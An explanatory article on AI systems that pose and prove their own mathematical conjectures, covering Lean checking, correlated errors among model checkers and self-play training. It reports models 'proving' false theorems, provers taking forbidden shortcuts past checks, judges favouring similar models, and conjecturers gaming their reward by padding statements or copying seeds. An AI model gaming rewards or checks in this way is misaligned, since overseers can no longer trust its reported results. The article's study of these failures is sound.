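# Catching errors when AI systems pose and prove their own conjectures

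## How an AI system poses and proves its own conjectures

Automated mathematical discovery is the use of computer programs to find and prove new mathematical statements. For decades, a program either searched for proofs of statements that people supplied or generated statements for people to prove. Some recent systems do both in a closed loop. They generate conjectures, try to prove them, check the proofs and reuse the results that pass, without needing a person in each round. Such a loop never runs out of problems, but the same language model, or closely related ones, may do every step. A mistake can then go unnoticed, and later results can depend on it before anyone outside the loop has looked at it.

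### Conjectures, proofs and proof assistants

*Conjecturing* (Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A theorem is a statement with a proof that leads from its hypotheses to its conclusion. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has put forward as true but no one has yet proved.

Examples can make a false conjecture look true. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number (divisible only by 1 and itself) for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. Someone who tested only those forty cases might reasonably conjecture that the formula always gives a prime, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Checking a finite list of cases can't prove a claim about all whole numbers, so a pattern found by testing still needs a proof.

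Another claim about the same formula, that n² + n + 41 is always odd, can be proved. One of any two neighbouring numbers n and n + 1 is even, so their product n² + n is even, and adding 41 makes the total odd. This is a written proof, meaning one in ordinary mathematical prose, as in a journal. A reader has to fill in the small steps and notice a bad one.

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. People write formal proofs with a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean converts what a person or a machine types into a proof term, and a small part of the software, the kernel, decides whether that term is valid. Pastorek (2026) describes this division of labour in *AutoGraphForge*: "the model only proposes and the kernel disposes". Most Lean work builds on mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics that hundreds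 of people wrote over several years. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that names in mathlib change between versions, so a proof has to match the right version.

The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Sivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with the equation x² − 4x = 0. A proof that x = 0 is a solution is valid, but it is an incomplete answer to "what are the solutions?" because x = 4 is also a solution.

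### One round of the loop

A round starts with the conjecturer, the model (or the role a model plays) that proposes statements. It takes in a library of definitions and proved results that later proofs may use, and outputs a batch of candidate statements. For example, after looking at some values of n² + n + 41, it might propose three claims: the value is always at least 41, always odd, and always prime.

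The filter selects the conjectures worth trying to prove. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) had a model write 12,289 statements in the style of 40 mathlib files. Lean could parse 10,950 of them. For all but 4,130 of those, Lean's search command found an existing theorem or earlier conjecture that immediately proved the statement. A standard automatic proof routine then proved 354 more, leaving 3,776. One of these steps would remove the claim that the formula gives at least 41. None of them checks whether the remaining statements are true, though, and Onda and colleagues warn that some may be false.

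Some filters therefore also search for counterexamples. Pastorek's system, still under construction, proposes inequalities and other relations between properties of graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them). It tests each conjecture on 348,207 graphs, then uses search algorithms to look for more counterexamples. Across five parallel runs, 8,281 conjectures survived the search in their own run. When Pastorek pooled the runs, counterexamples found in other runs disproved 1,413 of them. Whether a conjecture survives depends heavily on which cases the search covers. In the running example, the prime conjecture passes a search from n = 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40.

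Next, the prover, the model or role that tries to prove statements, receives a surviving conjecture, usually along with the library. It either passes on a candidate proof or stops without one. Its solve rate on a statement is the share of attempts that produce an accepted proof. The solve rate on "always prime" should be zero, and an accepted proof would mean that something in the loop is broken.

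The candidate proof goes to the checker, the program, model or person that decides whether to accept it. In many systems, the checker also returns an error message that lets the prover try again. The system adds accepted results to its library or uses them as training data. Once the library contains the oddness theorem, for example, the system might conjecture that any two values of the formula differ by an even number, and the prover can cite the stored theorem once for each value. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that grows its library from its own proof searches in this way. The resulting theorems also helped a separate language model prove more when they were included in its prompt.

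### Formal checks, judged proofs and two purposes

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that uses written proofs instead of proofs checked by a kernel. A language-model agent generates data, trains small models on it, turns the patterns in those models into conjectures, looks for counterexamples with mathematical software and writes proofs. Each proof then goes through an adversarial review, which aims to find faults. The system produced new theorems on four of five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics, with human redirection at one decisive point. Such a loop needs no formal version of the theory it works in, which is an advantage in areas that mathlib does not cover. However, accepting a proof depends on reading, which is fallible. Zeng and colleagues found that agents misapplied published theorems because they had missed conditions stated at the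 start of a section, far from the theorem itself.

Some loops are meant to produce training material for a prover, as Onda and colleagues' was. They took 192 of their conjectures, some true and some false, and rewarded DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model, for each proof that passed. Over 34 passes through the training data, with further conjectures added after the tenth, the share of successful attempts on the 192 rose from 9% to 22%, but the number of conjectures with at least one proof rose only from 47 to 50. The model mainly became more reliable at proving conjectures it could already prove. In self-play training, the conjecturer is also trained, based on how well the prover does. A false conjecture in a training loop mostly wastes computing time, since no proof of it should earn a reward.

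When an AI system is used to find new mathematics, someone has to decide which of its theorems are worth having. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, asked agents for one new conjecture from each of 30 papers. Some agents first charted how the theorems in related papers build on one another. Model judges more often preferred those agents' conjectures for significance (103 preferences to 54), but the other agents' conjectures for plausibility (84 to 39). The evidence is weak, because the differences could be due to chance when each paper is counted once. If the pattern holds, more significant conjectures are also more likely to look false.

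When an AI system writes its own questions, a badly written question can go unnoticed along with its answer. Systems that work on other people's problems avoid part of this difficulty. For example, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports an agent that used Lean to resolve 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and to prove 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

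### From Graffiti to loops that end in Lean

Programs proposed conjectures long before they could do much to prove them. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976–77) used hundreds of hand-coded rules of thumb and rediscovered primes and divisibility, according to the documentation of TxGraffiti, a present-day conjecturing program. TxGraffiti is named after Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz began in the 1980s that proposed inequalities between properties of graphs. *Automated Conjecturing VII* (2018) records that Graffiti was the first program whose conjectures led to published research. Mathematicians, including Erdős, did the proving.

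Mathematicians are still working on conjectures made by the Graffiti programs, now with machine help. Ferudun's *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves three conjectures from Graffiti.pc, a later version of Graffiti, one of them in Lean. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) refutes another Graffiti.pc conjecture with an infinite family of graphs.

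*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) combines proposing and proving in the Conjecturing-Proving Loop. OpenAI's o3 model proposes conjectures and tries to prove them. Lean discards proposals that are malformed or already follow from something known. The model gets up to 16 tries to prove each of the rest and receives Lean's error messages between tries. Proved theorems join the library, which the model receives in the next round for both proposing and proving.

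The starting library contained three definitions from topology, named only P1, P2 and P3 so that the model could not simply recall the literature. P2 stood for "alpha-open". A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior, where the interior is roughly the set without its edge and the closure is the set with its edge. Kasaura and colleagues tested whether the loop would find a known theorem that the overlap of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. It did so in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop, in which the model wrote each statement and its proof together, never found it, although it produced three times as many theorems (an average of 328 per run, compared with 106).

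Fixing a statement first and then trying several proofs yields a larger share of hard theorems than writing statement and proof together. Let s(T) be the chance that the model writes down statement T, and r(T) its solve rate, the chance that one proof attempt succeeds. Writing statement and proof together yields T in proportion to s(T) · r(T). Fixing the statement first and allowing N attempts yields it in proportion to s(T) · (1 − (1 − r(T))^N). Suppose the model is equally likely to propose an easy theorem with a solve rate of 90% and a hard one with a solve rate of 5%. Writing statement and proof together produces the easy one 18 times as often. With the statement fixed and N = 16, the model proves the hard one 56% of the time and the easy one almost always, so the ratio drops below 2.

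Reusing the libraries from the successful runs also helped o3, which proved the target again in 7 of 80 attempts with them and in 0 of 80 without them. The example proof that Kasaura and colleagues print cites none of the stored theorems. The model had picked up methods from the earlier proofs, so a library can influence later proofs that don't logically depend on it.

Kasaura and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and o3 to write a prose proof of the same theorem, sixteen times each. GPT-4o called the theorem false ten times and gave six wrong proofs, one of which reversed a subset relation near the end. o3 called it false all sixteen times, although it also found a Lean proof of it, so a loop that relied on o3's written answers would have discarded the theorem. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Kasaura and colleagues left out GPT-5 because it was too strong for the test from the start.

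Hu, Douglas and colleagues extend the Graffiti line of work to Lean in *Graffiti3Loop* (2026). They generate graph conjectures from tables of computed properties and translate them automatically into Lean. Where Lean versions allow, they use the tool Comparator to check that a submitted proof solves the intended problem and does not merely compile. They gave 330 selected conjectures to three openly available Lean provers without tools, and Lean accepted none of the proofs. Some outputs referred to parts of the library that had moved or did not exist, and others left goals unsolved or took forbidden shortcuts.

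Agents with tools and human guidance did better:

| Outcome for the 330 conjectures | Number |
|---|---|
| Proof checked in Lean | 17 |
| Disproof checked in Lean | 25 |
| Counterexample by computation | 85 |
| Likely true after a limited search | 203 |

At least 110 of the 330 selected conjectures, a third, were false. Hu and colleagues call their system the first loop to generate formal graph conjectures in Lean and attempt to solve them autonomously. The system did generate and attempt conjectures autonomously, but all 17 proofs came from the stage that involved people. In September 2026, Pastorek knew of no system in graph theory that had completed the whole process, from conjecture to proof, autonomously.

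### Self-confirming errors

A self-confirming error is a mistake that passes the loop's own checks because they share its cause, and that later results then depend on. Suppose the library in the running example wrongly defines "prime" as "odd and greater than 1". The conjecturer proposes that n² + n + 41 is always prime. The filter tests n = 40 with the library's definition and passes the conjecture because 1,681 is odd. The prover easily finds a proof, and the kernel correctly accepts it because the formal statement is true under that definition. The library now holds a theorem labelled "always prime", which any later proof may cite. An independent check is one whose failures are not tied to the failures of the thing it checks. In this case, a separate program that factors 1,681 would expose the error by returning 41 × 41.

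A wrong definition makes the stored theorem a misformalization, a formal statement whose meaning differs from the intended one. The conjecturer can also misformalize a single statement, or propose a vacuous theorem, which holds only because its assumptions can never all be true. Pastorek's translation into Lean is mechanical, but it is faithful only if the definitions match the intended properties, so Pastorek read the definitions by hand. Errors in the filter's data or code can also make it fail. Pastorek notes that an apparent counterexample to a well-established conjecture almost always comes from a bug in the routine that computed it, so the system compares its values with those from a second software package and an outside database.

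Later in the round, a prover may misuse a published theorem, as PatternMiner's agents did, and a reviewing model that misreads the theorem in the same way will pass the proof. A formal checker prevents most of these errors, though its software can have bugs and a prover may find a way around it. Once a wrongly accepted result is stored, it starts to spread through citation, use as an example, or training. Pastorek plans to add another filter that would assume surviving conjectures are true and use them to constrain what the generator proposes next.

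## Why a loop can confirm its own mistakes

Any checker that reads proofs will sometimes pass a wrong one. The damage depends on whether other checkers miss the same proof, how often the loop retries a false statement, and how much it later builds on the results it stored. The three calculations below roughly estimate each effect, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any real system.

### When two checkers miss the same proof

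Suppose a prover writes 300 right proofs and 700 wrong ones. A checker passes 90% of the right proofs (270) and 5% of the wrong ones (35). So 35 of the 305 accepted proofs, or 11.5%, are wrong. That is more than twice the 5% rate at which the checker passes wrong proofs, because the prover wrote more wrong proofs than right ones. If only 30 of the 1,000 proofs were right, the same checker would accept 27 right proofs and 48 or 49 wrong ones, so most of the results added to the library would have wrong proofs.

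A second checker with the same rates ought to help a great deal. Whether it does depends on which wrong proofs it passes:

| Illustrative case | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Wrong share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 270 | 35 | 11.5% |
| Second checker fails independently | 243 | 1.75 (average) | 0.7% |
| Second checker passes 80% of the wrong proofs the first passed | 243 | 28 | 10.3% |

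The overlapping checker can be just as strict as the independent one. Each can pass 35 of the 700 wrong proofs, but 28 of the overlapping checker's 35 are proofs that the first checker also passed. Someone who tested the checkers one at a time would see identical scores and might conclude that two rounds of checking leave fewer than 1% of accepted proofs wrong, when the true figure is about 10%.

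### When the loop keeps trying

Suppose a stricter checker wrongly passes only 1% of bad proofs, and the prover makes 100 independent attempts to prove a false conjecture. The probability that the checker rejects all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one bad proof gets through is about 63%.

Retries also go mostly to false conjectures. A prover finishes an easy true conjecture in a few tries, but a false one has no correct proof, so it uses up every attempt the loop allows. Kasaura and colleagues allowed 16 attempts in their loop, with Lean as the checker. If the checker instead accepted 1% of wrong proofs, each false conjecture would have a 15% chance of acceptance over 16 attempts. At least 110 of the 330 graph conjectures that Hu and colleagues selected were false. With that checker, 16 attempts at each of those 110 would add about 16 false theorems to the library,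 almost as many as the 17 proofs that Lean accepted in their study.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) describes how, if a system keeps sampling solutions until a checker accepts one, its accuracy tends towards the checker's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. In the first row of the table, precision is 88.5%, and no amount of resampling from the same prover would raise accuracy above that. For a false conjecture, the precision is zero, because every proof that the checker accepts is wrong.

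All this assumes that a model will try to prove something false. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the strongest model tested on BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark of theorems altered to be false, still "proved" them about 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a loop that asks again after every failure gives even a model that rarely makes this mistake many chances to make it.

### When later results build on earlier ones

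Suppose a theorem rests on 50 others, and each of those has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that the theorem rests on at least one error. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 for each of the 50. Reading the theorem's proof carefully doesn't help much, because its steps may be sound even if an earlier result it relies on is wrong.

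Machine-built libraries are already large enough for this to matter. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 479 pages of textbooks and research exposition into a Lean library of 4,116 declarations (such as definitions and theorems) in about three weeks. Their system ordered passages by dependency so that later declarations could use earlier ones. Lean checked all the proofs, so a 1% error rate would be far too pessimistic for them, but this checking does not protect against a wrong definition near the start.

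A theorem that rests on an error may still be true, and its proof may be repairable. Accepting a contradiction is much worse than other errors because in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a single contradiction makes every statement provable.

Suppose a loop wrongly accepts a proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Its library now implies that 1,681, the value at n = 40, is prime. In a later round, the loop computes 41 × 41 = 1,681 and stores the theorem that 1,681 is not prime. It can now prove any statement, such as "every whole number is even". An "or" statement needs only one true half, so from "1,681 is prime" the loop can derive "1,681 is prime or every whole number is even". But the library also contains the theorem that 1,681 is not prime, so it follows that every whole number is even.

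This argument works whatever the second statement says, so it proves every conjecture and its negation. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A mathematician who noticed the contradiction would look for the mistake, but a training process that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce the shortcut, and the prover's solve rate would climb towards 100%.

Contradictions at least make some errors easy to detect. If a loop accepts proofs of both a conjecture and its negation, something is wrong, regardless of which is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same idea to catch shared mistakes. They asked pairs of language models, drawn from 15 open models, to judge claims such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" along with their opposites. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error.

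Checking for contradictions misses any consistent error. For example, two models may both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and reject that it is smaller. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. The check would also miss the wrong definition of "prime" in the earlier library, since the library's theorems need not contradict one another.

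### Programs written separately that failed together

Much therefore depends on whether separate checkers fail independently. Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs fail independently, a wrong majority should be very rare.

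In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

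Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

The programmers made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and every common fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

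One explanation they suggest is that compilers and tests tend to catch one-off slips, so the faults left over are disproportionately the ones that many people make. If so, a bad proof in a loop that has survived the prover's own review and a first check should be more likely than the average bad proof to contain a mistake that the next checker also makes.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covered one small problem and did not prove N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method still criticized the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and another million random tests, with 23 models writing in three programming languages.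 Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

More than half of those 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs had the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

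Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the first average, and voting is good at overruling one bad program. Voting did much less to correct the shared error. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 tests and a trio failed 419.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt barely changed which tests the programs failed. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, which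 is worrying for mathematics because proofs often break at such cases.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Errors overlap in language models' judgements as well as in programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

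Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those similarities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew. Upgrading every model in a loop should therefore reduce the number of errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

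Some of this overlap could come from faulty answer keys, since two models that correctly disagree with a wrong key will both count as mistaken. That probably isn't the main cause. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on simple curated statements with almost no labelling mistakes, slightly above the 0.25 they found over all their data. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between the errors, and 1 means that two models err on exactly the same claims.)

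Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. If the correlation stayed the same, adding judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people often disagreed, so the task is quite different from checking a proof.

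In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that 67 language models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition-style math problems. A statistical model built from the correlations between every pair of language models predicted seven or eight such problems. Seventeen is a small count, and any faulty questions in the set would add to it. But the result is consistent with some problems defeating every model for a common reason that pairwise correlations don't fully capture.

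These measurements help to place the table's 10.3% case. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the two illustrative checkers, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.05. An 80% overlap then corresponds to ρ of about 0.79, which is higher than these studies typically found between different models. With ρ at 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues found, about 4% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. With ρ at 0.53, the average correlation in Chen's mathematics data, the figure would be about 7%. These are rough guesses, because the studies' tasks and error rates differ from those of proof checking. For two different models, the true share is probably well above the 0.7% for independent checkers and somewhat below the 10.3%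 for 80% overlap.

### Using one model as prover and checker

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and had them check their own solutions, those of models in the same family and those of unrelated models. Checking improved accuracy least when a model checked its own work and most when it checked an unrelated model's. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more likely the checker was to accept wrong ones. Training for reasoning made models better at solving problems and at checking unrelated models' solutions, but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

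Goel and colleagues found the same bias in models that act as judges. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across nine judges, models received higher scores when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after controlling for accuracy.

Using models from different companies may do little to stop a loop from accepting false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, which used classifiers that read the models' internal activations. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In the formula, the joint error rate depends on how often each checker is wrong as well as on the correlation, so switching to a less accurate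 checker from another family can easily make the loop less reliable.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge claims that neither had written. Lu and colleagues had models judge solutions that a model had written, which is closer to what happens in a loop. Similarity between writer and judge matters more in that setting. However, their models were mostly small by today's standards and graded final answers, not whole proofs. Together, the results suggest that accuracy should come first when choosing a checker for a loop, and that among equally accurate checkers, one unlike the prover is preferable.

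Some good evidence also supports same-model checking when the system around it is carefully designed. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs for human-supplied research problems. In early versions, one model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own arguments. The final design splits the checking into stages, compares the stated problem word for word with the original, and looks up every cited theorem. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17.

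That is an achievement, and it suggests that structure can make up for a good deal of shared bias. But 17 is a small sample. Even if 16% of the system's acceptances were wrong, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The experts also supplied the problems. In a closed loop, the model would have written those too, and a word-for-word comparison with its own mistaken statement would not reveal the mistake.

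A checker can also inherit a mistake through its instructions. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes this problem in its own system. The model under test wrote the condition for success, so the judge checked a condition that might itself be wrong. A better judge would not have helped. Checkers that share a specification or a design can have the same problem, even in formal software, where two Lean checkers have missed the same fault.

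### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculations assume that every wrong proof is equally easy to catch, but real errors vary a lot. A checker that passes 1% of bad proofs on average might catch every algebra slip and miss every misuse of a certain theorem. A prover could then submit 100 proofs with algebra slips and have none accepted, but its first proof that misused the theorem would pass. The attempts also aren't independent if the prover revises its proof in response to the checker's objections, and it may then find a kind of error the checker misses much sooner than it would by chance.

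Shared causes also change the third calculation, unexpectedly lowering the chance of resting on an error. If the 50 supporting results all depend on one definition that is wrong 1% of the time, that chance is 1%, rather than the 39% it would be if the errors were independent. But when the definition is wrong, all 50 results fail while still agreeing perfectly with one another. Taking that agreement as reassurance would be the same mistake as counting nine correlated judges as nine votes.

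Testing can't fully establish how independent two very good checkers are, because it would take too many trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million wrong proofs get past both checkers, someone would need to run them on about three million proofs known to be wrong and find that none got past both.

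## What the conjecturing model learns to propose

The calculations above treated the mix of true and false conjectures as fixed. In self-play training, that mix changes from round to round as the conjecturer shifts towards whatever earns the most reward, so a small flaw in the reward can shape most of what it proposes. The flaws researchers have found so far mostly produce true statements with valid proofs, but the statements are padded, copied or pointless, and a prover learns little from them.

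### One round of self-play

The usual way to train a prover is expert iteration, in which the prover attempts a fixed list of statements, trains on the proofs that pass, and tries the list again. Progress stalls once the remaining statements are too hard. In *STP* (2025), Dong and Ma describe a point in training when only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on 79,000 unproved statements succeeded.

Their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) adds conjectures of intermediate difficulty, and one language model both writes and proves them. Each round has four steps:

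1. A program picks a seed theorem that the prover has already proved, along with its proof and one lemma (a supporting result) that the proof uses.
2. The conjecturer takes these as input and writes a new, related statement.
3. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each statement still unproved in the original dataset, and Lean checks every attempt.
4. The program selects correct proofs to train the prover, and suitable conjectures to train the conjecturer.

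In one case, the seed theorem was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, and the conjecturer proposed that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true but strange, since the seed already implies that the remainder is 0.

The conjecturer trains only on conjectures that the prover proves in one to eight of 32 attempts, a solve rate above 0 and at most 1/4. The lower limit excludes everything the prover failed to prove, including every false statement, and the upper limit excludes conjectures that are already easy. A successful proof must also use the lemma from the seed, which keeps the conjecture close to its starting point.

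Dong and Ma then apply a filter for elegance. They divide the length of a conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and drop the lowest-scoring 20%. A long statement with a short proof scores badly, because its difficulty probably comes from clutter. The filter removes the same share of every batch, so if most of the conjectures are contrived, most of the contrived ones will stay.

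A last step keeps the conjectures varied. In early runs, the conjecturer drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when the seeds included number theory, an example of mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few types. The program now matches each unproved statement in the dataset to the most similar conjecture, using the model's internal representations to measure similarity. Conjectures with more matches get more weight in training, up to about three times the average. The program looks for the weighting that minimizes the Wasserstein distance (a measure of how much one distribution has to shift to become another) between the conjectures and the unproved statements.

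STP's scores are now out of date. It proved 28.5% of the statements in its main training set, LeanWorkbook, up from a previous best of 13.2%, and 65.0% of miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems. Later the same year, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof scored 99.6% on a corrected version of miniF2F.

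Dong and Ma examined 20 of the statements that STP had not proved and judged only 7 of them provable. Many of the others lacked a necessary assumption. If that sample is typical, the reweighting step pulls the conjecturer towards a set of statements that are mostly false. The conjecturer still trains only on provable conjectures, so reweighting can't directly teach it to write false statements, but the dataset would be a poor guide to what is worth proposing.

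### Statements that are hard only because they are long

A theorem may have a low solve rate because it is deep or because it is cluttered. One sample output from STP includes, as half of a longer claim, the inequality 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4 for positive a, b and c that add up to 1. Each fraction equals 1, so the inequality reduces to 3 ≥ 3/4.

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, had already met this problem with Minimo, a system that starts from nothing but the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory. Its model begins with random parameters, and a set of grammatical constraints ensures that whatever it writes is at least a well-formed statement. Training then favours conjectures that the current prover can prove, but only with difficulty. By the last of five rounds in group theory, the conjecture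 with the longest proof was this one:

for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here e is the identity, the element that leaves anything it multiplies unchanged, so the left side is e. The right side is (g⁻¹)², which is also e by assumption. After five rounds, the system had produced a conjecture that took nine steps to prove but reduces to e = e, which was among its earliest conjectures. Poesia and colleagues trace this to Minimo's fixed library. The system can't store lemmas or introduce definitions, so the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer.

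Minimo could also collapse in the other direction, as its conjecturer got stuck on easy statements when trained without data from failed proof searches. At first, the prover succeeded on only 10–20% of conjectures, so the conjecturer had few good examples to learn from. Poesia and colleagues fixed this by also collecting statements proved during failed searches. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the system can add that statement and its proof to the training data.

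The clearest measurements of collapse come from a much longer run in Lean. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, start from 3,323 target problems. For each one still unsolved, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related statement, and the prover makes eight attempts at it. The reward for the conjecturer is

R = (1 − s) × G,

where s is the solve rate and G is a quality score from a third model, the Guide. The first factor drops to 0 if the prover never succeeds, or if the solve rate is in the top 30% of the batch. One success in eight attempts gives s = 1/8, so the statement earns 7/8 before the quality score.

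The Guide awards up to 5 points for relevance to the target problem, up to 2 for a simple conclusion, and 1 if every assumption is needed. A very complex conclusion reduces the whole score to 0, and therefore the reward too, whatever the solve rate. A conjecture that scores 6 out of 8 and has one success would get a reward of 7/8 × 6 = 5.25, before the system rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.

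Bailey and colleagues then repeated the run without the Guide, leaving 1 − s as the whole reward. The share of conjectures with "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with under 10% in the target problems. The average conclusion grew to almost ten times the length of the average in the target problems. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to their levels in the target problems.

"Or" may have become so common because "A or B or C" is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding another part to a true statement can never make it false. But each added part is one more thing the prover can waste time trying to prove. Padding therefore lowers the solve rate with little risk of pushing it to zero, which is what the reward favours.

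Changing the reward can produce a different shortcut. *CompassPlay* (2026), which uses the same 3,323 problems, rewards a conjecture if training on its proof would move the prover's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a reference proof. In the Lean experiments, the reference was the proof of the seed theorem. The conjecturer had that theorem in its prompt, so the surest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, many of them the same theorem with its variables renamed. Under a plain difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which is zero for an exact copy, suppressed the copying.

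### How much the collapse costs

Bailey and colleagues measured success by the share of the target problems that the prover solved at least once. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off:

| How the conjecturer works | Long-run result on the 3,323 problems |
|---|---|
| Trained with the Guide | 67.1% solved (fitted) |
| Trained without the Guide | 65.5% solved (fitted) |
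| Frozen (never trained) | Worse than both, but better than using no conjectures |
| Trained without the Guide and not shown the unsolved problems | No better than using no conjectures |

The solve rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher with the Guide, a smaller difference than the collapse would suggest. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and the run with the Guide was ahead throughout training, so the benefit is probably real. But someone who watched only the solve rate would hardly have noticed that most of the conjectures had become long chains of "or". The number of usable training problems would have been misleading, because it went up when the Guide was removed.

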